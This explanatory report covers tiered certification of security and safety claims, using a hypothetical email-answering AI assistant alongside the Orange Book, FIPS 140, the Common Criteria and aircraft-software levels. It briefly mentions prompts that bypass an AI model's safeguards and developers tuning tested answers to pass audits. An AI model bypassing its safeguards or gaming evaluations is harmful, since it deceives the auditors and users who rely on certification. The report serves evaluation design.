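# Tiered certification of security and safety claims about learned AI systems

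## What does it mean to certify a system to a level?

In certification, an independent body examines a product against published criteria and states in writing that the product meets them. Some schemes end in a pass or a fail. Others assign the product one of several levels, as FIPS 140, the North American standard for cryptographic modules, does with its four. Tiered certification has been used in computer security for about forty years. Extending it to artificial intelligence (AI) is harder because much of an AI system's behaviour is learned from data rather than explicitly programmed.

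The usual argument for certification is that buyers cannot judge products themselves. In *Foundations of Computer Security*, a lecture course at the University of Texas at Austin, Young points out that most customers lack the expertise to work out what security they need, find a product that provides it and deploy it. Expert evaluation to a common standard spares them part of that work. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, applies the argument to AI in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), saying that a rigorous, independent and voluntary scheme could help people navigate the AI market. Requiring certification before release would amount to licensing, which some commentators fear would favour established firms.

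### From a claim to a certificate

Consider a hosted assistant that reads and answers a company's email. It has four parts. A language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, drafts the replies. A filter inspects what the model produces and blocks anything that should not go out. Tool permissions determine what else the model can do, such as search the mailbox or send a message. A server runs these parts and connects them to the outside world. Letters from all of the company's customers sit in the same mailbox, so the vendor offers three assurances:

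- The assistant never discloses one customer's mail to another.
- The vendor did not train the assistant on customer mail.
- Nothing can bypass the filter, because every output passes through it.

A claim is a statement about the system that somebody could check. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, source code or training records. An evaluator gathers the evidence and judges it. A recognised authority accredits the evaluator, not the product, by checking that the laboratory is competent to do this work. The certificate records which claims the evaluator has checked and the result for each.

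In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) represent certification as a triple, ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is the property, ToC is the "target of certification", and E is the procedure for collecting evidence, such as a set of test cases. A certification authority defines the triple and an accredited laboratory carries out E. For the vendor's first assurance, p is confidentiality between customers, ToC is a particular version of all four parts, and E might be ten thousand ordinary and hostile emails with a rule for judging the replies. If E used only ten emails, the certificate would be very different, even for the same property and product.

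A certificate covers only the target, but readers often assume it covers more. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that none of the computers with a US government security rating at the time had network software inside the evaluated product, although many of them would end up on networks. Installing that software formally voided the evaluation. Readers could make the same mistake with the email assistant. If the laboratory tested it without permission to edit a shared calendar, the certificate does not cover its use at a company that turns that permission on.

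A certificate also does not guarantee that the product is free of flaws, since no evaluator can try every input. A low rating, or no rating, is weak evidence of bad security. The National Research Council imagined two identical products, one built by cleared staff in a guarded facility with extensive documentation, the other built by uncleared staff with little paperwork. The second would probably get a much lower assurance rating because the evaluator would have less evidence to assess.

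### The Orange Book

Graded evaluation of computer security began with the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the "Orange Book". The US Department of Defense (1985) issued the standard edition in December 1985, replacing a first version from August 1983. By 1970, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by an engineer who took part, the Air Force's airlift command already wanted to process classified missions on mainframes that people without security clearances also used. A Defense Science Board task force had just concluded that existing technology could not do this safely. The department spent most of the 1970s paying for secure operating systems of its own, then decided to grade commercial ones instead.

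The resulting scale has seven classes in four divisions.

| Class | Name | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | The product went through evaluation and met no higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who else reads their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability through logins and audit records |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels on data, with access rules that users cannot waive |
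| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model, extended to every part of the system; attention to covert channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A small, tamperproof core that mediates every access |
| A1 | Verified design | The same functions as B3, with formal specification and verification of the design |

In the Orange Book, "certification" means assessing a whole system for a particular mission, and "accreditation" means the formal approval to operate it. What people now call certifying a product was then called "evaluation". The Department of Defense insisted that a finished product evaluation did not approve the product for use in any specific environment. Even so, the National Research Council found it common to hear that a network of many computers from different vendors "needs to be B1", as if a product's grade could carry over to everything built from it.

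The published criteria also needed a lot of interpretation. A draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a likely C2, but in 1984 RACF was rated C1. People discussing the rating at the time attributed it to the lack of a safeguard to keep leftover data from deleted files out of new ones. That requirement was clear from the text, but others were less clear. Lipner recounts years of argument between vendors and evaluators over which parts of a system counted as "named objects" and so needed access controls. Vendors ended up writing design documents that were read mainly by the evaluators.

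Most demand was for the lower and middle classes. Of the 76 evaluations Lipner tabulates for 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four at A1. The scheme was meant to produce systems in the high classes, but commercial customers did not want the mandatory access rules those classes required, and the government market was too small to persuade vendors to build them. By 1999 governments had agreed on an international successor, the Common Criteria. Lipner judges that the Orange Book's costs outweighed its benefits overall, although he grants that the ordinary C2 features are now common.

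### What a level can measure

Suppose the vendor advertises the email assistant as "level 3". This could refer to the strength of its protections, such as filtering, keeping each customer's mail under a separate key, and asking a person before sending anything unusual. It could refer to how thoroughly the assistant was examined, for example by a laboratory that had the source code and spent six months trying to make it leak. Or it could refer to the failure rate the assistant must meet, say fewer than one leak in ten million replies. Industrial safety standards use levels in this last sense, and require a lower rate of dangerous failures where a failure would do more harm.

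A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. The assistant might have every protection on the list but never have been independently examined. Or a laboratory might examine it for six months and find that it leaks constantly.

The Orange Book combined two of the three in its grades. Moving from C2 to B1 mostly adds protections, while moving from B3 to A1 adds only more analysis of the design. The National Research Council called this "bundling" and saw advantages in it. Evaluators gain experience by seeing many products at the same few grades, vendors have a small number of targets to build for, and a buyer cannot easily order a senseless combination, such as elaborate access controls with no audit trail. But bundling was also rigid, so a vendor that built protections beyond the list got no credit for them. It also led naive buyers to believe that picking the right grade would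 solve their security problem.

In 1990, European governments instead drafted criteria, known as ITSEC, that gave a product two separate marks, one from F1 to F10 for its functions and one from E0 to E6 for how thoroughly evaluators had checked it. E1 required testing, E3 required access to the detailed design and source code, and E6 required formal models with formal correspondences between them. The National Research Council worried about the number of possible combinations but still recommended somewhat less bundling of the two. That seems right for AI too, because a buyer is even less likely to guess what went into a single number.

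Some recent proposals for AI grade only the examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is an audit that typically takes a few weeks and mainly uses the interface available to paying customers. The fourth is continuous verification designed to catch active deception by the audited company. A higher level means the auditors can be more confident in their conclusion, even if they conclude that the system is dangerous.

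It is reasonable to examine a system more deeply when its failure could do more harm. The Department of Defense reasoned that assurance should rise with risk, so a machine with more sensitive data and less trusted users needed a higher class. This rule is for choosing which level to require, and a deep examination still does not measure how often the system fails.

### Three kinds of claim

The vendor's first assurance, that the assistant never discloses one customer's mail to another, is a behavioural claim. Such a claim is about what the system does on a stated range of inputs, and "never" makes that range every email anyone could send. Testing could refute the claim by finding a single leak, but it can't establish the claim because there are far more possible inputs than tests. A careful certifier would therefore limit the claim to specific kinds of messages and attacks.

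The second assurance is a process claim, a claim about how the system was made. Testing the finished product can produce evidence against this claim but little evidence for it. If the assistant recites a customer's letter that is nowhere in its mailbox, that suggests the letter was in the training data, but the letter may have been there even if the assistant never recites it. Anisetti and colleagues note that some attacks can infer from a model's predictions whether an item was in its training set, but that these attacks fail when the application returns only a final label. The vendor's own records of data and training are better evidence.

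The third assurance is a design-level claim about how the vendor built the system and why that makes it behave as required. A close precedent in computer security is the "reference monitor", which the Orange Book adopted from a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach protected data. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The Department of Defense listed a "front-end security filter" among the forms the mechanism could take.

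To check that the email filter is always invoked, an evaluator traces every path by which text can leave the server. Tool permissions are the most likely weak point. For example, if the model can put text in a calendar invitation that goes straight to a customer, that text is an output that skips the filter. If the evaluator finds no such path, the third claim holds. The first claim may still fail, because a filter that checks every reply can miss leaked information that the model has paraphrased, so the two claims need separate evidence.

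Anisetti and colleagues applied a similar division to a program that detects malicious software. They examined its training data, training process and behaviour to assess its resistance to disguised attacks. The data passed because a search found no samples planted by an attacker. The process failed because the developers had used neither of the two strengthening techniques named in the criteria. The behaviour failed because the program caught no disguised malware, when the criteria required it to catch more than 95 per cent. They attribute the behavioural failure to the process failure, which is plausible, but testing one program is not enough to establish it.

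### Why nobody can check weights against a specification

A neural network, the kind of program inside the assistant's language model, is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which large language models have billions. Engineers choose the arrangement of the arithmetic and start with random weights. They feed in an example, such as a passage with its next word hidden, and measure how far the network's guess is from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses become good. The engineers specify the goal, the data and the procedure, but no one decides what any particular weight should be.

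In the most demanding evaluations of ordinary software, the evaluator matches the security policy to a formal specification, the specification to the source code, and the source code to the program that runs. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, has no detailed specification for its weights to match, so the evaluator cannot complete this sequence. Anisetti and colleagues conclude that no existing certification scheme can be adapted to machine learning, but their reasons apply only to the language model and, if it too is a trained network, the filter. The claim that every output passes through the filter is mostly about the server and the tool permissions, which are conventional software.

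### What the evaluator can see

The claims an evaluator can check depend on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual grades. With black-box access, the evaluator can only submit inputs and look at outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. An intermediate arrangement lets the evaluator run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, which suits vendors that fear theft.

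More access allows stronger tests. A black-box evaluator can write hostile emails by hand or search for them by trial and error. A white-box evaluator can also compute which changes to an email make a leak more likely, and can retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. A black-box evaluator also cannot test the filter separately, so when a reply is harmless, they cannot tell whether the model behaved well or the filter caught a bad draft.

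An evaluator also needs more than the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to source code, documentation, training data and internal test results, and they say evaluators need it in addition to the model itself. The three assurances about the email assistant require quite different things.

| Claim | Kind | What the evaluator examines | Access required |
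|---|---|---|---|
| Never discloses one customer's mail to another | Behavioural | Replies to ordinary and hostile emails | Black-box at least; white-box for stronger attacks |
| Vendor did not train it on customer mail | Process | Data inventories, training code, saved training checkpoints | Training records |
| Nothing can bypass the filter | Design-level | Output paths, tool permissions | Server code and configuration |

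*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents alone cannot. This is compatible with the case for deeper access. A developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault, so outputs alone are a poor basis for certifying a system to a high level.

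The terms have no settled definitions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as part of white-box access but typically not training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, and uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts, tool records and configuration without the weights. With that grey-box access, an evaluator could examine much of the email assistant's routing, whereas a grey-box evaluator as Casper and colleagues define the term might see the model's word probabilities but nothing on the server. A buyer therefore can't tell what the laboratory could access from a certificate that mentions only "grey-box testing", and the certificate would need to list it.

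## How does FIPS 140 validate a cryptographic module?

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or generates the secret keys for doing so. It may be a single chip on a smart card, a whole encrypting router or a software library. Buyers can't judge a module by using it, because badly encrypted data looks as scrambled as well-encrypted data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore sets requirements for modules in FIPS 140. In 1995, NIST and the Canadian government founded the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) to confirm which modules meet them. Before that, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office assessed encryption products itself, with no standard requirements. Now US federal agencies that need cryptography must use validated modules,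 and NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

The standard has had three editions. Lee, Smid and Snouffer wrote the second, FIPS 140-2, which is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001). Cooper and Schaffer (2019) wrote the third, FIPS 140-3, which has the same title and has replaced FIPS 140-2. The new edition keeps the four levels, but the 2001 text is still the fullest free account of what they require, because FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard that most readers have to buy.

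### What the vendor declares

Suppose a vendor makes a card that fits inside a server and encrypts everything the server sends to a branch office. The vendor first declares a boundary, a perimeter around all the hardware, software and firmware in the module. The vendor may exempt a component inside the boundary from the requirements only if it shows that the component does not affect security and documents the reason. If the module is software, the FIPS 140-2 boundary also includes the processor and the other hardware that store and protect the code.

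The vendor then identifies every way into and out of the card. FIPS 140-2 requires four logically distinct interfaces, for incoming data, outgoing data, commands and status signals, although they may share a physical socket. If a module can also pass traffic through unencrypted, it must require two independent internal actions to turn on this bypass, so that a single error cannot expose the data, and it must show whether the bypass is active. The vendor also supplies a finite state model, a diagram of every state the card can be in, such as self-test, normal use or error, and the events that move it between them.

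The most important document is the security policy, which sets out the rules under which the module operates. Some rules come from the standard, and the vendor may add others. The policy is the closest thing in FIPS 140 to a list of the claims the laboratory will check. The CMVP publishes a version of it with each validation so that buyers can compare it with their needs.

A module must offer at least one approved algorithm, meaning one that NIST has adopted or recommended. It may also offer non-approved algorithms in a separate mode of operation. At levels 1 and 2 of FIPS 140-2, it is enough for the security policy to explain how to tell which mode the module is in, but at levels 3 and 4 the module itself must indicate the mode.

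### Testing algorithms against known answers

For a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm normally has exactly one correct output. A tester can feed the module inputs and compare its outputs with answers worked out in advance. A single wrong bit is a failure, so the comparison requires no judgement. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, a companion to the CMVP, validates algorithms this way. The laboratory must complete these validations before it submits the module.

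The tests cover a tiny sample of the possible inputs, since a 128-bit key alone can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. They are still good evidence, because encryption algorithms mix every part of the input into the output, so most programming errors make nearly every output wrong. An error that appears only on rare inputs could go undetected. An algorithm's standard may also contain rules that these tests do not cover, and NIST makes the laboratory responsible for confirming that the module follows them.

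Some functions have no single right answer. Certain signature algorithms produce a different signature each time, so the module may instead sign some data and check that the matching public key verifies the signature. Random number generators are harder to test. FIPS 140-2 requires a module to compare each block of random output with the previous one and report a failure if they are identical. This catches a generator stuck on one value but not one that counts upwards. Under FIPS 140-3, the laboratory must also complete any required validation of the entropy source, which supplies the unpredictability.

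Each time the card powers up, it must also run known-answer tests on its approved algorithms and check that nobody has altered its software. If any test fails, it must enter an error state in which it performs no cryptography and releases no data.

### The laboratory's examination

The vendor chooses and hires a laboratory accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, a US body. Individual testers must pass an exam. NIST bars a laboratory from testing any module that it helped to design, build or code, or in which it has a financial interest. The laboratory may write a few of the required documents, such as the security policy, but only by reorganizing material that the vendor has already produced, and it must record where each part came from.

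The laboratory works from a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module for it to satisfy a given area at a given level. Each assertion specifies what evidence the vendor must provide and what the tester must do. For instance, one assertion for a level 3 card might be that opening the cover erases the keys. The vendor would supply the circuit design and explain how the erasure works, and the tester would open the cover and confirm that the keys were gone. The laboratory must answer each test instruction separately rather than refer to another answer. It also reviews the documentation and the source code.

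If the card fails a requirement, the laboratory tells the vendor, who corrects the card or its documents and resubmits them. This can happen many times. The laboratory submits a report only after concluding that the card conforms, so the public list contains only modules that passed. A buyer can't tell from a listing how many attempts the card took.

### Review and listing

Staff from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the report the laboratory submitted and send back technical questions. The laboratory consults the vendor where necessary and has 90 days to respond before the CMVP puts the review on hold. When the reviewers have no more questions, the CMVP issues a certificate number and adds the module to its public database. In FIPS 140, "validation" means this government confirmation that the laboratory's report shows conformance.

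The reviewers also monitor the laboratories, which receive penalty points for errors such as leaving technical questions open, ignoring published guidance or overlooking a security flaw. If a laboratory accumulates 12 points in two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation for this work. This gives the laboratory a reason to be strict with the vendor that pays it.

The database entry gives the module's exact version and the configuration the laboratory tested. NIST leaves buyers to check that the version on sale is the validated one. If a vendor changes the module without going back through the programme, the changed module is no longer validated.

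Anyone can challenge a validation afterwards, including a competitor or an academic. The challenger must submit a signed request that names the certificate and the assertions the module allegedly fails. The CMVP sends the request to the laboratory that did the original testing and asks for its opinion, then makes its own decision. The laboratory is well placed to answer, but it has to judge whether its own testing was wrong.

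### Eleven areas and one overall level

FIPS 140 divides its requirements into 11 areas. FIPS 140-3 kept the number but changed some of the areas.

| Area in FIPS 140-2 | What it covers | Area in FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Module specification | Boundary, components, approved algorithms, security policy | Same |
| Ports and interfaces | Every path into and out of the module | Module interfaces |
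| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use which functions, and how they prove it | Same |
| Finite state model | All operating and error conditions | No separate area, although vendors still supply the model |
| Physical security | Enclosures, seals and tamper circuits | Same |
| Operational environment | The operating system that runs the module's software | Operating environment |
| Key management | Creating, moving, storing and erasing keys | Sensitive security parameter management |
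| Electromagnetic interference and compatibility | Limits on radio interference | No separate area |
| Self-tests | Checks at power-up and during use | Same |
| Design assurance | Version control, delivery, development and user guidance | Life-cycle assurance |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defences against attacks that have no agreed test | Same |

FIPS 140-3 adds two areas, software/firmware security and non-invasive security. The second covers attacks that leave the module physically intact.

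Under FIPS 140-2 a module gets a separate rating in each area. The rating is the highest level at which it meets all of that area's requirements. The overall level is the lowest of these ratings:

overall level = min(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₁)

where r₁ to r₁₁ are the ratings in the 11 areas, leaving out any area that does not apply. A card with level 4 physical security and level 2 authentication is therefore a level 2 module. Some areas have the same requirements at every level, such as self-tests and the finite state model. There the module receives whatever rating matches its overall level, so these areas never lower the result.

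The overall level can hide differences between areas. For example, a Samsung software module that provides cryptography to the rest of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has an overall level of 1. Its published security policy gives it a 1 for authentication and for key management, "N/A" for physical security because it is only software, and a 3 for electromagnetic interference. That 3 is unrelated to cryptography and means that a device meets the US interference limits for equipment used in homes, which are stricter than the limits for business equipment that apply at levels 1 and 2.

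Taking the minimum prevents a vendor from making up for a weak area with a strong one, which an average would allow. However, a module with one weak area gets the same overall level as a module that is weak throughout. A careful buyer can tell them apart by checking the individual ratings in the security policy, which makes this a better arrangement than the Orange Book's single grade.

### The four levels

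The levels differ most visibly in how well the module resists somebody who has it in their hands.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication | Operating system for software (FIPS 140-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | None required | Any, with a single operator |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | By role | Evaluated at EAL2 or higher |
| 3 | Strong enclosure, with circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover | By individual identity | Evaluated at EAL3 or higher, with extra requirements |
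| 4 | Complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity | Evaluated at EAL4 or higher, with extra requirements |

The EAL numbers are evaluation assurance levels from the Common Criteria, which succeeded the Orange Book. FIPS 140-2 therefore relied on a second certification scheme for assurance about the operating system the module ran on.

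At level 2, a thief could still open the card and read the keys, but would leave a broken seal. At level 3, the card erases any unencrypted keys as soon as someone removes the cover. Any ventilation slits must have a bend or a barrier so that nobody can slide a probe through unnoticed. Level 3 also requires an operator who enters a key by hand to enter it in encrypted form or in several parts, whereas levels 1 and 2 allow an unencrypted key.

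Level 4 is for modules that operate in places with no physical protection. On a circuit board, the envelope might be a flexible sheet printed with a winding electrical track, so that drilling or cutting through it breaks the circuit and triggers the erasure. Attackers can also overheat a module or vary its supply voltage to make it malfunction in ways that reveal its secrets. A level 4 module must detect such conditions or pass tests showing they do not compromise it.

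With role-based authentication at level 2, the card checks whether someone may act in a role, such as administrator, without establishing who the person is. From level 3, it must identify the individual. FIPS 140-2 also requires that a random guess have less than a one in a million chance of success, and that all the attempts possible in one minute together have less than a one in 100,000 chance. A six-digit PIN fails because it has exactly a million possible values. A seven-digit PIN passes if the card accepts no more than 99 attempts a minute, since 100 attempts would have exactly a one in 100,000 chance.

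These limits are the same at levels 2, 3 and 4, as are the approved algorithms and their known-answer tests, so a level 4 module does not encrypt data any more strongly than a level 1 module. NIST calls the levels "qualitative". A higher level requires better protection around the cryptography and better evidence about the design, but it does not guarantee any particular failure rate.

### The ladder of design evidence

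As the level rises, the vendor must also do more to show that the module's design implements the security policy. The FIPS 140-2 requirements are cumulative:

- **Level 1:** The vendor explains how the design corresponds to the security policy. It supplies the source code, with comments that show how each component corresponds to the design, and the schematics or equivalent listings for any hardware.
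- **Level 2:** The vendor adds a functional specification, an informal description of the module, its external ports and interfaces, and what the interfaces are for.
- **Level 3:** The vendor writes the software in a high-level language, which is easier to review than low-level code. It may use some low-level code where performance depends on it or where no high-level language is available. A similar rule applies to hardware that the vendor designs in a hardware description language.
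- **Level 4:** The vendor writes a formal model of the security policy in a mathematical notation such as set theory, and argues that the model is consistent and complete. It annotates every component with preconditions, which must hold when the component starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it finishes. It then gives two informal proofs, one that the formal model corresponds to the functional specification and one that the annotated design does.

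In the formal model, the rule that no key ever leaves the card unencrypted becomes a statement that no output contains an unencrypted key in any state the card can reach. The functional specification describes a service that encrypts keys before exporting them. In the code, the export routine might have the precondition that an authorized operator has logged in, and the postcondition that the output contains only the encrypted key. The informal proofs then have to show why a routine that meets these conditions provides the service in the specification, and why that service satisfies the model.

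The proofs are arguments for people to read, and no computer has to check them. The list also doesn't include a proof that the code achieves its postconditions, so the evaluator has to check that by reading and testing the code. Level 4 is therefore less demanding than ITSEC's E6, which requires formal correspondences. At the lowest levels, FIPS 140-2 is stricter, because its evaluators get the source code at level 1, while ITSEC's get it only from E3.

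The vendor can give a complete proof for some parts of a module. If a level 3 or 4 module lets operators enter a key in n parts, the vendor must prove that any n − 1 of them reveal nothing about the key except its length. With two parts, the vendor can pick a random string A as long as the key K and compute B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. Someone who has only B learns nothing about K except its length, because exactly one A would have produced B for each possible key, and all values of A are equally likely. Someone who has only A also learns nothing else about K, because the bits of A were chosen independently of the key.

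### What FIPS 140-3 changed

FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and the CMVP could accept submissions under it from September 2020. NIST had published its own draft of a third edition, *Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009), but later retired it. The final edition instead adopts two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, a purchased copy is for one person's use, and NIST offers a limited number of copies to people who sign a licence agreement. Relying on international standards should help vendors that sell in several countries, but makes it harder for an ordinary buyer to look up what a level requires.

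North American validation can still differ from the international standards. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, the CMVP may change, add or remove requirements for vendor evidence and laboratory tests. Companion documents replace the ISO lists of approved algorithms and authentication methods with NIST's own.

The ISO standard also grades the vendor's own testing. An overview by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, lists functional testing at the lower levels and low-level testing at the higher ones. Functional testing checks that the module as a whole does what its specification describes. Low-level testing examines individual components, so it can find a faulty routine that the rest of the module conceals. FIPS 140-2 has no equivalent grading of tests, since its levels grade documents and programming languages. The ISO standard also keeps the preconditions and postconditions,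 according to atsec.

FIPS 140-3 also changed the treatment of non-invasive attacks, which measure a module from outside. For example, a card may draw slightly more power when it processes a 1 than a 0, and an attacker who records its power consumption may be able to work out the key. FIPS 140-2 put these attacks under "mitigation of other attacks". The vendor had to document any defences it claimed, but the laboratory did not test them. A module could therefore pass at level 4 without anyone checking whether its power consumption revealed its keys. FIPS 140-3 gives non-invasive attacks their own area, and a NIST companion document covers the measures for testing defences against them.

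### What the certificate leaves to the buyer

FIPS 140-2 warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and that using a validated module does not guarantee the security of the system around it. The operator is responsible for deciding whether the module's protection is adequate and for accepting the remaining risk. The certificate in the example would remain accurate even if the server wrote every message to an unprotected log before passing it to the card, or if an administrator left the card in its unapproved mode.

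The warning is hard to reconcile with how the US government uses the list. An agency that needs encryption must buy a validated module, however good the alternatives are, so validation is in practice a condition of sale. NIST designed the requirements against attackers seeking a worthwhile return, such as hackers, organized crime and economic competitors. It aimed to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Whether a given level achieves this depends on what the module protects and where it is installed, which the laboratory does not examine.

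## Does a higher level mean deeper testing and fewer flaws?

NIST describes FIPS 140 validation as a way to give government agencies "a security metric" for buying equipment. If a level measures security, products at higher levels should be harder to break. That is plausible where evaluators examine those products more closely, but less plausible where a higher level mostly means a longer list of protections. Four established certification regimes differ in what increases from one level to the next.

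| Regime | Levels, lowest to highest | What rises with the level | What the level leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 (cryptographic modules) | 1 to 4 | Mostly protections around the keys, plus some design evidence | How often the module fails |
| Common Criteria (IT products) | EAL1 to EAL7 | Design evidence, depth of examination and strength of the attacker considered | Which protections the product has |
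| DO-178C (aircraft software) | E to A | Number of objectives, independence of the checks and code coverage | How often the software fails |
| IEC 61508 (industrial safety systems) | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Required reliability | Whether the software really achieves it |

### Design evidence in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smartcards to operating systems. The vendor writes a "security target", which describes the product, the security functions it claims and the conditions under which they should work. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations go wrong, reports that more than thirty countries recognise the certificates. An evaluation takes months or years and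 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven evaluation assurance levels. Each level is a package of evidence from the vendor and checks by the evaluator. One of the checks, vulnerability analysis, has its own five grades, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Level | Main additions | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
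| EAL1 | Independent tests against the specification; no help needed from the developer | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Basic design description; evidence of the developer's own tests | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Modular design; source code, of which the evaluator examines at least part | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
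| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation; well-structured code | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies; simple, layered design | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formal presentation of the high-level design; evaluator confirms all the developer's test results | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A higher EAL means a deeper examination, but the vendor chooses which security functions to claim, so an EAL6 product may have fewer of them than an EAL2 product.

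The vulnerability analysis is at the same grade in EAL2 and EAL3, and again in EAL6 and EAL7. Vendors can also add a single stricter requirement to a level, usually shown by a plus sign. An "EAL4+" chip whose vendor added vulnerability grade AVA_VAN.5 has to resist a stronger attacker than an ordinary EAL5 product. A buyer who mainly worries about attacks should look at the vulnerability grade before the EAL.

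The top levels suit only some products. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line, and EAL7 is currently practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality" that engineers can analyse formally. A language model with billions of weights is far from fitting that description.

The United States has stopped using EALs in its own scheme. Its laboratories evaluate every product in a category, such as network devices, against the same "protection profile", a published list of requirements with prescribed tests. Patel points out that this makes products within a category easier to compare, but no longer grades them by how deeply they were tested. For the vulnerability analysis, laboratories usually search public sources for known flaws, then try to exploit what the search suggests. The analysis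 assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel thinks buyers imagine something much more ambitious when they hear that a product has passed "penetration testing".

### How evaluators score an attack

Attack potential is a rating of the effort an attack takes. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, guidance from a European project on secure systems, lists the five factors that the general Common Criteria method uses: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, assigns up to 19 points for elapsed time (more than six months), 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge of the product, 10 for a difficult window of opportunity and 9 for equipment.

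The score of an attack a is the sum of its points:

S(a) = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

The product passes if every working attack the evaluator finds scores at least 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5.

Suppose an expert (6 points) takes three weeks (4) to break into a router, using specialised equipment (4), public documents (0) and a unit that was easy to obtain (1). The attack scores 15, so the router can still pass at AVA_VAN.3 but fails at AVA_VAN.4. Now suppose somebody publishes a tool that automates the attack. An amateur can then use it in an afternoon on an ordinary laptop, so the points for time, expertise and equipment fall to zero and the attack scores 1. The router now fails at every grade, although nobody has changed it. The score for a prompt that bypasses an AI model's safeguards could fall in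 the same way, since a prompt that may take an expert weeks to find can be copied in seconds.

The smartcard industry deals with this by having evaluators give one score for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it once somebody has worked out how. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) calls this distinction essential for understanding an attack, but adds the two scores to get the final rating. In the ranges GlobalPlatform gives, time counts for up to 6 points in identification and up to 10 in exploitation, so an attack that is slow on every card earns more points than one that is slow only once. Adding the scores is still a weakness, because a high score for difficult research can offset a low score for easy repetition, and an attack that anyone can repeat on millions of cards does the most damage.

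The rating also depends on which attacks the evaluator finds. An undiscovered attack has no score, so the lowest score is only an upper limit on the effort needed to break the product, and a better evaluator can only lower it. Patel notes that the methodology can require evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but cannot require them to find an unknown flaw. The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs with a paperclip and a small hole in its case. The attack would have scored very few points, but according to Patel nobody had thought of one that took so little effort.

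EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and bases its labels on the vulnerability grade. A "substantial" certificate corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and a "high" certificate to AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. For most buyers this is more useful than an EAL because it gives some information about the attacker. However, "high" is a broad category. On the general scale, a product can earn it despite a known attack that scores 14 points, while AVA_VAN.5 rules out any known attack below 25. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate guide to rating attacks at AVA_VAN.5. The guide also covers the use of "open samples", devices on which evaluators can load their own test software, and samples whose secret keys or PINs evaluators already know.

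### Code coverage in aircraft software

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns levels according to what would happen if the software failed. They range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as flight controls, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level D has 26 objectives, level C has 62, level B has 69 and level A has 71. The number rises little from C to A, but level A requires someone other than the author to check 30 of the objectives, compared with five at level C.

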